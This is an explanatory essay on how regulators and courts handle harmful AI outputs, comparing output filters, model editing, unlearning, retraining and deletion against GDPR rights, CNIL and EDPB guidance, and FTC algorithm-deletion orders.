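# Correcting or retraining an AI model when harm is found: what governance can rely on

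## How harmful outputs arise and what can be changed afterwards

Post-hoc correction of an AI model is any change short of retraining that a developer makes after training to stop a harm. Retraining means training a new model from the start on a changed dataset. Regulators and courts face a choice between the two because AI models can generate text that exposes private details, accuses people falsely or helps someone make a weapon. How well a developer can remove one harmful thing from a model and leave the rest alone depends on how that thing got into the model, and in some cases on whether it is there at all. Legislators and judges often assume that developers can do this.

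### Training and weights

A language model generates text one fragment at a time. Each fragment depends on the text before it and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections between its simple processing units. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a real document, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to make the same error less likely. This process repeats over billions or trillions of examples.

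The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it from the web, and try to filter out duplicates, private details and dangerous material. Pretraining on that data takes weeks or months, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In later stages, called post-training or fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on smaller sets of chosen examples and reward the answers they want. Most of what a model can state about the world comes from pretraining, while the later stages do more to shape how it responds. A model can therefore learn to refuse a request for someone's address even though its weights can still produce the address.

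One web page about a person shifts a great many of a model's weights by tiny amounts, and millions of other pages shift the same weights, so the weights do not hold separate documents as a disk holds files. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that developers have no clean way to find one piece of information in the weights and delete it. At a July 2025 meeting held by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, technologists described the information in a model as "tangled up", according to Gray and Smith's summary, *Technologist Roundtable* (2025).

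### The model and the product around it

Most people use models such as GPT-5 only through products such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and checks on content. The developer adds written instructions, called a system prompt, to every conversation. A search tool fetches web pages or database entries for the model to use. Filters check requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. The developer can change the system prompt, search tool and filters without changing the model's weights.

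A harmful answer can come from a model's weights or from the software around them. If a chatbot repeats an accusation from a web page that its search tool fetched, the weights may not be the cause, and the developer can remove the page from the search results. If the weights themselves produce the accusation, a filter in the product protects only that product's users. This is a serious limit for open-weight models, because the developer has published the weights and anyone can download and run them without the filter.

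### Three kinds of harm

Suppose a website once published a woman's home address, and a chatbot now gives it to anyone who types her name. The address is memorised data, meaning training text or personal details that a model can reproduce. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) lists people's addresses among the personal data in the web text used to train ChatGPT.

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, measured how often this kind of reproduction happens. They tested Pythia, a family of open models whose training data is public, on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses that they had confirmed by hand in that data. They gave each model up to 80 tokens (words or parts of words) of the text that preceded each detail in the original document, and recorded the model's most probable continuation. The largest model they tested, with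 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model reproduced nearly 20% of the email addresses but only 3 to 5% of the phone numbers. An attacker would have to know the preceding words to use this method, and the Pythia models are small by present standards. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on most commercial models.

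Suppose a chatbot, asked about a schoolteacher, answers that he served two years in prison for fraud. He has no conviction, and no document in the training data says he has one. Such a false claim is an invented statement, often called a hallucination. The model generates it by the same process as a true answer. Training on court reports and biographies has shaped the model's weights so that a certain kind of sentence tends to follow a name, and for this man the sentence is false. People have already gone to court over statements like this.

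Memorised and invented details can look identical in a model's output. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) counted leaked emails and phone numbers by first collecting every string with the right format, "real or invented", and then keeping as verified only those that also appeared in the training data. Someone who finds a phone number in a chatbot's answer usually cannot check it against the training data.

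The third harm is usable knowledge about something dangerous, as when a user asks how to make a toxic gas and gets instructions that work. The content is true, and much of it is ordinary chemistry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A developer can leave a particular paper on virus design out of the training data. But Bogen and colleagues give "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" as an example of latent information, a pattern that a model learns across many documents and that no single one need contain. Gray and Smith illustrate the idea with two sentences: Lucy is going to John's house on Saturday, and John's house is in Washington. Together they imply that Lucy will be in Washington on Saturday, though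 neither sentence says so.

Only the home address has an obvious source document in the training data. A search can find the page, but people write the same address in many ways and the developer has to find every version. A search for the teacher's conviction finds nothing, while one for the toxic gas finds many textbooks, patents and safety sheets, most of them harmless and useful.

A model may output a true private fact that no document in its training data states. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer who retrains a model without one person's data. A user then enters that person's address and age group, and the model correctly guesses something about the person's health from what it learned about similar people. Makhlouf and colleagues call this inference, as opposed to memorisation, and deleting the person's own records does not prevent it.

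### The remedies in order of depth

The remedies differ in whether they can achieve removal or only suppression. Removal takes away the influence of particular training data on the weights. Suppression stops unwanted content from reaching the user, whether or not the weights could still produce it. The table lists the remedies in order, from those applied at the surface of the product to those that change the model itself.

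| Remedy | What it alters | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Software around the model that blocks or alters certain answers | The weights, and any answer the filter fails to recognise |
| Changed instructions | The text that the developer adds to every conversation | The weights; the model may not follow the instruction |
| Added search | The facts available to the model when it answers | The weights, including any false or outdated version of the fact |
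| Further training | Weights, through new examples that favour refusals or better answers | Much of what the model learned earlier |
| Model editing | A small part of the weights, to replace one fact with another | Nearly all the other weights |
| Unlearning | Weights, so that the model behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge | Possibly traces of that data or knowledge |
| Partial retraining | Everything the model learned after a certain stage | Everything it learned before that stage |
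| Full retraining | All the weights, in a new model trained on a changed dataset | Whatever the remaining data can still teach; the old model, unless someone deletes it |
| Withdrawal | Further supply of the model | The weights, and copies that users already hold |
| Deletion | The developer's own copy of the weights | Copies and derived models in other hands |

The first three remedies are clearly suppression. Bogen and colleagues also classify further training and model editing as suppression, even though both change the weights, because they target what the model generates and don't guarantee that the influence of the training data is gone. Full retraining achieves removal, but only of the documents that the developer found and left out.

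Unlearning is harder to classify because the term covers several methods. Approximate unlearning methods adjust a model's existing weights to try to make it behave as if it had never seen a "forget set", the training data whose influence they are meant to remove. How closely they succeed has to be tested by experiment. Many researchers also call full retraining "exact unlearning", and some count output filters as unlearning. A regulator who reads that a company has "unlearned" something should therefore ask which method it used. In mid-2025 the answer was probably a filter, since the experts at the roundtable agreed that developers did not yet routinely use exact or approximate unlearning.

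Partial retraining is possible if the developer saved a copy of the model just before adding the troublesome data. Training can then resume from that copy with the data left out. This may work well for customer records added during fine-tuning, but it may save little work for a web page from the middle of pretraining, because the developer has to repeat all the training that came after it.

Withdrawing or deleting a model does not correct it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall tries to take back models already supplied. A court or agency can also issue a model deletion order, which requires a company to destroy a model because of how the company made or used it. US lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement.

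Removing information from a model's training data does not guarantee that the model will stop producing it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number. A developer can delete every document containing the number and retrain, but the new model may still generate it, having learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Suppression blocks information from appearing in answers but does not remove it, and sometimes the filter itself has to store it. To block an address reliably, a filter needs the address, or some coded form of it, to compare answers against, so the product still holds the detail that the person wanted gone.

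### The European rights to accuracy, rectification and erasure

European data protection law is the clearest example of rules for stored records being applied to models that do not store records. Article 5(1)(d) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify, without delay, data that is inaccurate given the purpose for which they use it.

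Two articles of the same Regulation give people rights based on this principle. Under Article 16, people can have inaccurate data about themselves corrected without undue delay and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a supplementary statement. Under Article 17, they can have data erased if, for example, the organisation no longer needs it, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn and has no other legal basis. The right to erasure does not apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression, a legal obligation, public health, some archiving and research, or legal claims. Under Article 19, the organisation must also tell anyone who received the data about the correction or erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

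A bank employee can find a customer's record in a database, correct or delete it, and search again to check the result, all without changing any other customer's record. The EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, describes the law as technology-neutral, so the same duties to correct or delete personal data apply to a model that contains it. But Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Models in the dark*, point out that steps that are trivial for a database are complex and costly for a model. The developer cannot determine what a model holds by looking through the training data, because the model does not memorise all of that data and also generates things that were never in it.

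These rights cover the three harms unevenly. The woman whose address was leaked has a natural claim to erasure. The schoolteacher has a claim to accuracy, but there may be no entry for the developer to rectify. Instructions for making a toxic gas concern no identifiable person, so the GDPR provides no remedy for them.

EU lawmakers are discussing a text that treats removal and suppression as separate duties. The European Commission has proposed a new paragraph for Article 9 of the GDPR, which covers sensitive data such as health or religion. An organisation that finds such data in an AI model "shall remove such data", according to the wording reprinted by the Council of European Dentists, CED (2026). If removal takes disproportionate effort, the organisation must instead keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties. According to the Commission's explanation, quoted by the law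 firm Pinsent Masons, this mainly concerns memorised data whose removal would require re-engineering the model. The proposal is not law. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report.

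The Commission's draft would accept suppression where removal costs too much, but people disagree about whether suppression is enough. Some hold that developers should correct the model while it stays in use, because changes to the product or the weights can stop a harm quickly and well enough. Others answer that only retraining without the offending data, or deleting the model, removes anything, and that the law should require one or the other. A third group wants regulators to control outputs and uses, whatever the model contains. The main disagreement is over whether a remedy must change the weights or need only keep the harm from reaching people.

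## The case for correcting the model already in use

A chatbot that gives out one woman's home address may also help millions of other people write letters, fix software or study for exams. Those who favour correcting the model in use argue that she should get a quick remedy and that everyone else should keep the service. A developer can add an output filter to block the address while the model keeps running. Training a replacement takes weeks or months, and the chatbot will keep giving out the address during that time unless the developer filters it anyway.

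The argument rests on proportionality, the legal principle that the burden of a measure should match the harm it prevents. If a filter already stops a large model from giving a phone number to anyone who asks, retraining the model to remove the number would cost the developer a great deal and add little protection. A grave or widespread harm could still justify retraining, but supporters of this position treat that as the exception.

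### The French regulator's guidance

CNIL, the French data protection authority, has published the most detailed official version of this reasoning, although it ranks retraining above filters as a method. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (5 January 2026) covers requests about training datasets separately from requests about models. CNIL says that changing a model, unlike correcting a dataset, raises new problems that call for "realistic and proportionate solutions". People have rights over the model itself only if someone could extract personal data from it, which CNIL considers generally possible with large language models trained on public sources.

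The developer must first find out whether the model holds data about the person. CNIL accepts that developers generally cannot locate everything a model has memorised about one individual, so it recommends that they test the model with carefully chosen prompts and ask the person for help. The woman could send the prompts that produced her address. The developer must also check whether the address came from the model's weights or from a web search. If the tests are inconclusive, CNIL recommends telling her that the model may have memorised her data.

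To assess the request, the developer then weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person if the model discloses it against the developer's freedom to conduct a business. CNIL gives invented statements as an example of such a risk, including false claims that someone committed a crime or has died. The weight given to that freedom depends on how feasible the remedy is, how much computing, staff and money it needs, and how much environmental damage it causes.

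CNIL gives two examples of how this balance may come out:

- A large language model correctly informs users about the work of public figures, and one of them asks the developer to erase them from it. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse.
- A developer has trained a model for insurance companies on real cases. A man whose case is in the training data discovers that certain questions bring out the financial settlement of his claim. The developer must in principle propose a solution.

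The woman with the leaked address falls between these examples because she is a private person, like the insurance claimant, but her complaint concerns a general-purpose model that is very expensive to retrain. CNIL's factors suggest that the developer owes her a remedy and that a filter could be enough.

CNIL calls retraining the most effective remedy because it erases or corrects data "at the heart of the model". The developer can change the dataset and retrain only if it still has the data. It may retrain periodically to handle many requests at once. The GDPR normally requires a response within one month, which the developer can extend by two months for complex or numerous requests. If the next training run falls outside that period, CNIL allows a filter in the meantime. A developer that receives a request on 1 March and plans to retrain in September has until 1 April to respond, or 1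 June with the extension, so a filter can protect the person until the retraining.

The developer must supply the new version to its users, if necessary under contracts that require them to update. CNIL also wants developers to encourage anyone holding an earlier version to delete or replace it.

Where retraining is disproportionate, temporarily or permanently, CNIL recommends other measures, particularly filters. The developer has to show that its filter is effective and robust, by which CNIL means that nobody can get around it. A developer that blocks only the exact prompt in a complaint would not meet this standard.

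CNIL prefers general rules against producing personal data to a list of people who have complained. Under such a rule, software can recognise names, addresses and similar details in an answer and replace them before the user sees them. This also protects people who have never complained, and the developer does not have to keep a file of those who have. A list can expose the people on it, because if a chatbot behaves differently when asked about one name, an outsider may be able to work out that this person's data was in the training set and that the person complained. CNIL therefore asks developers who use a list to secure it and test for this risk.

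General rules suit products that have no reason to output personal data, such as the insurance model. But a general chatbot has to name people to answer questions about politics or history. Its developer could block all home addresses but could hardly block every statement that a named person went to prison. So the schoolteacher whom a chatbot falsely describes as a convicted fraudster would probably need an entry on a list, which CNIL permits where general rules do not work.

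CNIL accepted in a press release, *AI and GDPR* (2025), that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request. In this later guidance, it warns developers that they may eventually have to meet requests they can refuse now, if techniques such as unlearning improve. Developers therefore have a reason to keep records of the requests they turn down.

### Deleting the source data and waiting for the next model

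Some companies do less than CNIL recommends. Divija Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, defends their practice in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to Kota, when someone asks for erasure, privacy teams delete the source data everywhere they store it and exclude the person from future training runs, fine-tuning and feedback. They do not change the models that have already learned from the data.

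Kota argues that a company can guarantee and audit this exclusion today, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable or verifiable enough for legal compliance. Kota also argues that retraining would do little for the person's privacy, because one person's influence is spread thinly across billions of weights. Kota attaches three conditions: the training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests show that the model is not memorising or leaking data. If any of these fails, Kota accepts that the company should reconsider a planned retraining.

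Under these conditions, the argument applies only to people whose data was used to train a model but does not appear in its output. It leaves out the woman with the leaked address, because the leak shows that the model has memorised her data. She would need a filter until the next model arrives, as CNIL recommends. Kota also acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested the position, so companies that rely on it do not know whether a regulator would accept it.

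The promise to exclude someone from future training is easiest to keep for data tied to an account. Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, introduced terms in 2025 that keep conversations users delete out of future training, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Data from web pages is harder to exclude because many people share a name, and a new copy of a deleted page can turn up in the next collection of web data. Anthropic says that it does not link personal data in its training material to specific individuals, and that this limits its ability to find one person's data when asked. CNIL suggests that developers index the web addresses they collect from, so that people can point to the pages that concern them. Without such an index or something similar, a developer cannot reliably exclude a person whose details are scattered across the web.

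### What the large providers offer

The largest providers mostly offer to change what their products output. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* invites people to ask the company to keep certain information about them out of ChatGPT's responses. Applicants send links to the relevant conversations, their reasons and proof of identity. OpenAI can refuse a request after weighing factors such as the person's role in public life, the sensitivity and age of the information, and the public interest in it.

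OpenAI judges accuracy on the evidence that the applicant sends and says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts. The schoolteacher would therefore have to show that he has no conviction. In its *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, OpenAI adds that it considers requests for correction or removal in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". OpenAI does not say in either document whether it uses a filter, further training or another method.

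OpenAI also tries to keep personal data out of its models. OpenAI (2025) reports that it excludes websites that mainly compile personal information, removes duplicate content, and uses a tool called Privacy Filter to mask personal details before training. It then trains its models to refuse requests for private information, even when that information is available online. These measures reduce the number of people who need a correction, but they do not help someone whose details still end up in the training data.

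Anthropic likewise asks people to report specific responses, with the prompt or a screenshot. If Claude produces false personal information, Anthropic promises "a reasonable effort" to correct it but warns that this may not always be possible because the models are technically complex. Google tells people in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* that they may have a right to object to the use of their data or to have inaccurate data in responses corrected. They can file a request through a help page or from a menu below the response. Google does not explain there how it makes the correction.

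Meta apparently offers less. According to a Meta form quoted by Redact, which sells privacy tools, Meta provides no way to correct or delete third parties' personal information used for its AI. Redact notes that people in the EU and the UK still have a right to object.

None of these companies promises to retrain a model in response to an individual request. Their policies fit the proportionality argument, but they don't show how well the companies' measures work, because they give no figures for how many requests succeed or how often a blocked detail reappears.

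### What the position needs to be true

The case for correcting a model in use depends on the correction holding. A filter that blocks a woman's address when someone asks in English must also block it when someone asks in French or requests it one letter at a time. The filter must work in every product built on the model, and the developer must carry it over to each new version. If the address still gets out, the filter's low cost does not justify it, because the woman has not received the protection that was supposed to make retraining unnecessary.

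The correction must also do little damage elsewhere. A filter on a common name could block answers about everyone who shares it, and a rule against all phone numbers would hide a hospital's number. Changing the weights carries a similar risk, since the same weights contribute to many unrelated answers. Supporters cannot claim that a correction spares other users if it makes the product noticeably worse for those users.

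Finally, someone has to be able to check that the correction worked. CNIL puts the burden on the developer to show that a filter works. The person who complained can usually only ask the chatbot again, and one acceptable answer proves little. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the same question can produce different answers because responses contain an element of randomness. A convincing check would need many prompts, each repeated many times, and preferably a tester who does not work for the developer.

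### The objection that the data stays in place

Critics reply that a filter hides personal data without erasing it. An EU proposal would let an organisation block sensitive data from a model's outputs when removing it from the model takes disproportionate effort. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that this would allow such data to remain in AI systems. KIberblick reports that the member states kept the rule in their October 2026 negotiating position. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), accused them of creating "massive loopholes for AI" across the GDPR.

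Supporters of correction answer that people are harmed when information reaches someone, and that a filter can stop it from getting there. CNIL itself lists robust filters around the model among its solutions "to prevent personal data processing". A filter checks the model's answers, so it can also block statements that a retrained model might still infer or invent.

Under the EU proposal, the organisation would also remain responsible for protecting data it leaves in place. The think-tank report *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (CERRE, 2026) recommends that the duties to avoid, remove and protect sensitive data apply throughout a model's life, so a developer could not meet them by installing a filter once.

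A filter works well for a chatbot that people can reach only through the developer's own servers. It is much weaker for open or stolen weights, because whoever has the weights can run the model without the filter. Filters also leave a legal difficulty, because the GDPR gives people a right to erasure and CNIL acknowledges that filters do not delete data from the model. Regulators can accept a filter as a proportionate substitute for erasure, but they cannot treat it as erasure.

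The argument is weakest when the developer had no right to use the data. Kota assumes lawful training when arguing that existing models should be left alone. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says the orders that authorities can make after unlawful training include erasing the whole model.

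## The case for retraining or deleting the model

The case for retraining or deletion is strongest where the developer broke the law to get its training data. Suppose the developer had found the woman's home address in a stolen customer database, not on a public website. A filter could keep the address out of the chatbot's answers, but the developer would still own and earn money from a model built partly from stolen data.

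A developer cannot pick one person's record out of a model's weights, but a new model trained without the database containing that record cannot have memorised it. The new model may still infer things about the person, but the developer no longer needs to show that a filter reliably blocks the record. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* similarly reasons that, to remove illicitly collected data completely, a company must also delete the algorithms trained on it.

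The other argument concerns profit. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a commissioner at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that companies that collect data illegally "should not be able to profit from either the data or any algorithm" they develop with it (quoted by the law firm Mintz, 2024). Meredith Whittaker, a former adviser to the agency, told CyberScoop (*The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool*) that fines of a few million dollars mean nothing to large technology companies because "the data and the models are where the money is".

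The arguments about data and profit can lead to different remedies. A retrained model should satisfy someone worried about the data, as should any model from which nobody can extract personal details. But someone worried about profit wants the company to give up the model even if it reveals nothing about anyone. European guidance mostly follows the argument about data, while the FTC has relied more on the argument about profit.

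### What European authorities can order

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out what a national data protection authority can do when a developer has trained a model on personal data without a legal basis. The authority can fine the developer, temporarily limit the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If erasing that part is impossible, the authority can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if this is proportionate. It can order the developer to erase unlawfully processed data even if nobody has complained.

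Whether a developer can retrain a model is relevant to whether an order to delete it is proportionate. The EDPB gives retraining as an example of how a developer could remedy a breach, and authorities may take such remedies into account before choosing an order. The EDPB does not say whether the possibility of retraining should count for or against deletion. A developer that can retrain without the unlawful data may argue that deletion is unnecessary, and the authority may answer that deletion does less damage when the developer can build a replacement.

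Authorities may also weigh the risks to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. Given these factors, a small model trained mainly on stolen medical files is a much more likely candidate for deletion than a general chatbot whose training data included a few unlawfully copied pages.

The EDPB then uses three scenarios to consider what unlawful training means for later use of the model. Suppose a start-up trains a diagnostic chatbot on patient records without a legal basis.

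In the first scenario, the start-up runs the chatbot itself and the model still contains personal data. If the authority orders the start-up to delete the records, the start-up can no longer process them in the running product either. Without such an order, the authority decides case by case how far the unlawful training affects whether running the chatbot is lawful. If the start-up relies on the legal basis of "legitimate interest", its interests have to outweigh the risks to people's rights, and the earlier breach is part of that assessment.

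In the second scenario, a hospital group acquires the model and runs it. The group has to show that its own processing is lawful, and the authority should ask whether the group checked how the start-up had trained the model. That check should have covered where the data came from and whether a regulator or court had already found an infringement. Riskier uses may require a more thorough check. Filters that the group cannot bypass are also relevant to the assessment, as is a declaration under the EU's AI Act that the system complies with data protection law, although the declaration does not settle the matter.

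In the third scenario, the start-up makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. If running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the earlier breach should not affect that operation. The developer has to prove that the model is anonymous, which means that the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through queries, must be insignificant, taking into account all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Jambert and De Cicco, two members of the EDPB's secretariat, comment in their presentation *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (2025) that "the bar is high".

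The third scenario is hard to reconcile with the argument about profit. A company that trained a valuable model unlawfully could keep it by proving that it is anonymous, unless the authority used its power over the original training to order otherwise. The EDPB preserves that power in all three scenarios, and its opinion does not affect measures that other authorities may take under the AI Act.

The opinion covers only training without a legal basis. The EDPB mentions that developers may break other GDPR rules during training but does not analyse them, so the opinion is little help to the schoolteacher who complains that the chatbot's statement is false.

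### Deletion orders in the United States

The FTC first used the remedy against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. About 270,000 people downloaded the quiz app, which gave its maker access to data on up to 87 million people, according to MediaPost's *Cambridge Analytica Duped Facebook Users, FTC Finds*. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to destroy the data and any work product derived from it even in part, "including any algorithms or equations", and to confirm the destruction in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The company was already bankrupt and did not oppose the FTC's motion. The agency placed similar duties on the app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, and on Alexander Nix, the company's former chief executive.

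The FTC's order against Everalbum, proposed in January 2021 and finalised later that year, is the clearest example of a company having to destroy working AI models. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app that about 12 million people had installed. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the company took millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop face recognition technology. It had told users that the app would not apply face recognition unless they turned it on, but most users could not turn it off until April 2019. The company also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them.

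Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, Everalbum had 90 days to destroy all models and algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from its app's users. It also had to destroy face embeddings, the strings of numbers a system computes from a face, unless the users had consented to them. The phrase "in whole or in part" makes the order very broad, covering even a model trained mostly on lawful public images.

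The FTC accused WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo of collecting children's data without parental permission through a weight-loss app marketed to children as young as eight. In a March 2022 settlement with the government, the companies agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million. A legal commentary on JD Supra found no indication of which algorithms the settlement covered, or whether there were any.

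The FTC's December 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid mainly concerned how the company had used face recognition, not how it had obtained its data. Rite Aid had used the technology to look for suspected shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed and searched customers, and sometimes accused them in front of friends or family. The agency banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid, which had built its database with two outside companies, also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

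In 2023 the FTC also required Ring, Amazon's security camera company, to delete algorithms derived from videos that Ring had unlawfully reviewed, and proposed a similar term for an education technology company, as CyberScoop reported. In February 2024 the FTC required the antivirus company Avast to have the products and algorithms derived from its users' browsing data deleted.

None of these companies had to destroy a general-purpose language model. Rite Aid's database held tens of thousands of images and served one purpose. Everalbum's models were more sophisticated, but the company compiled four training datasets in two years and, after testing, discarded the technology it had developed from the first two. A developer could hardly discard a large language model so readily, because pretraining one takes so much computing. Many other companies may also have built products on it. The FTC's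 orders show that an agency can make a company destroy a specialised model within about three months, but they leave open what would happen if it tried this with a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

The orders are also weak as legal precedents. Cambridge Analytica did not contest its case, and the others ended in settlements. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers who advise companies on these risks, pointed out in 2022 that the FTC can often get terms in a settlement that a court might not grant. They expected the agency to keep seeking model deletion unless a court ruled that it had no such power.

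### The FTC's retreat since 2025

The FTC has since become more reluctant to order deletion. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan told the agency to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel those that unduly burden AI innovation. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order*, the agency then cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service. That order restricted a feature for generating reviews but did not require Rytr to delete a model.

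At a privacy conference on 30 March 2026, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained available but "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". Hughes and Whitford (2026), who reported his remarks in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, noted that the agency had also required no data deletion in a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy.

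On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an outside company access to nearly three million user photos, contrary to its privacy policy and without restricting how the company could use them. The settlement prohibits OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices but does not require them to pay anything or delete any data.

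Clarifai, which develops face recognition software, received the photos in 2014. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reported that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them. By then, Clarifai had had about 12 years to benefit from the photos. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the OkCupid settlement did not order the deletion.

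The FTC can therefore still order this remedy, but a company that trains a model on unlawfully obtained data today has less reason to expect it than a company did in 2023. A later commission could return to the earlier practice, since only the agency's policy has changed.

### California's AB 1008

California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the definition of personal information in the California Consumer Privacy Act to make clear that it can exist in many formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. A company subject to the Act can no longer argue that a model contains only numbers and that its duties therefore end with the training dataset.

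AB 1008 supports the premise that a model can contain personal data, but it does not follow that the model must be retrained or deleted. The law does not specify how a company should delete information from a model, and it does not mention retraining. It also refers to AI systems, not models, so a developer might argue that a system with a reliable filter is not capable of outputting the information, even if the model's weights could produce it.

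Californians can ask a business to delete only the personal information that it collected from them. This would help a customer whose chats or account records were used in training. The Act excludes much publicly available information, so the woman whose address came from a public website might have no right to deletion in California, although she would have a claim under the GDPR. The right to correct inaccurate information also covers data from other sources, so it may be more useful to the schoolteacher, if a court accepts that the company holds the false statement.

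### Child sexual abuse images in training data

The case for removal is clearest when the training material is itself illegal. In most countries, possessing sexual abuse images of children is a crime, whatever the purpose. A developer that finds them in a dataset has no legitimate interest in keeping them that an authority would need to weigh, and filtering the model's answers does not remove the files from the developer's servers.

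In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported 3,226 suspected entries of this kind in LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion links to images with captions. Outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. Developers had used parts of the list to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download. LAION, the non-profit behind the list, took it offline, then published a cleaned version in August 2024.

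The images clearly have to be deleted from the dataset, but it is harder to decide what to do with the models already trained on them. The suspected entries made up fewer than one in a million of the dataset's entries, and Thiel cautioned that they did not necessarily have a drastic effect on what a model could produce. An image generator that has learned from lawful pictures of children and lawful adult pornography may be able to combine the two. Retraining without the illegal images would not remove that ability unless the developer also excluded one of the two lawful kinds.

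There is still good reason to stop using the old model, because some of the images appeared repeatedly in the dataset, which makes a model more likely to reproduce a particular victim's likeness. Thiel recommended that developers withdraw models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards, where feasible. For these victims, the arguments about data and about profit both support withdrawing the model, and few people would say that the cost of retraining should outweigh the victims' interest.

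### Deterrence and the size of the penalty

Supporters of deletion also argue that it deters other companies. Gesser and colleagues explain that the threat is serious because a complex model can take years and millions of dollars to develop, and the same tainted dataset may have gone into several models. If one model's output feeds another, the company may have to destroy both. Deletion also fills a gap in the FTC's powers, because the Supreme Court has barred the agency from using one of its main legal routes to recover money. Everalbum paid no penalty, which Chopra (2021) called "unfortunate" in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, but he welcomed the requirement that the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

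The threat of deletion may also make companies keep better records. Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, told CyberScoop that a company that cannot show which data went into which model is likely to have to delete more. A company with good records can limit what it must delete by proving that its other models never used the tainted data.

The main reply is that a company's loss may bear no relation to the wrong it committed. Suppose two companies each train a model on the same 1,000 unlawfully collected customer records. One spent $50,000 on a model that sorts complaints, and the other spent $500 million on a general-purpose model. If both must destroy any model developed "in whole or in part" with the records, the second company loses 10,000 times as much for the same breach. Its users, who did nothing wrong, also lose the service. Legal scholars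 have developed this criticism further.

A company can also lose too little from deletion. Everalbum, now called Paravision, stated in its compliance report to the FTC that it had confirmed the required deletions and that its face recognition technology ranked among the best in the world. It had trained that technology on public datasets, images of consenting employees and images bought from suppliers. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt before the FTC ordered it to delete anything. Chopra pointed out that Google, YouTube and Facebook had kept their algorithms in earlier settlements, so the largest companies did not always face the remedy.

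Supporters can answer that the company with the $500 million model chose to mix unlawful records into it, and that a penalty can deter without exactly matching the harm. US law gives them some support because, as Gesser and colleagues note, the FTC can impose remedies broader than the unlawful conduct in order to prevent future violations. But deterrence also depends on whether companies believe an agency will carry out the threat. The more valuable and widely used a model is, the harder it is for an agency to order its destruction, so the threat may be least credible against the companies that would lose the most.

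An authority could reduce this mismatch by ordering the developer to train its next model without the unlawful data and to delete the current one by a fixed date. The developer would pay for retraining and lose the old model, and its users would keep the service in the meantime. Such an order works only if the developer knows which records to leave out.

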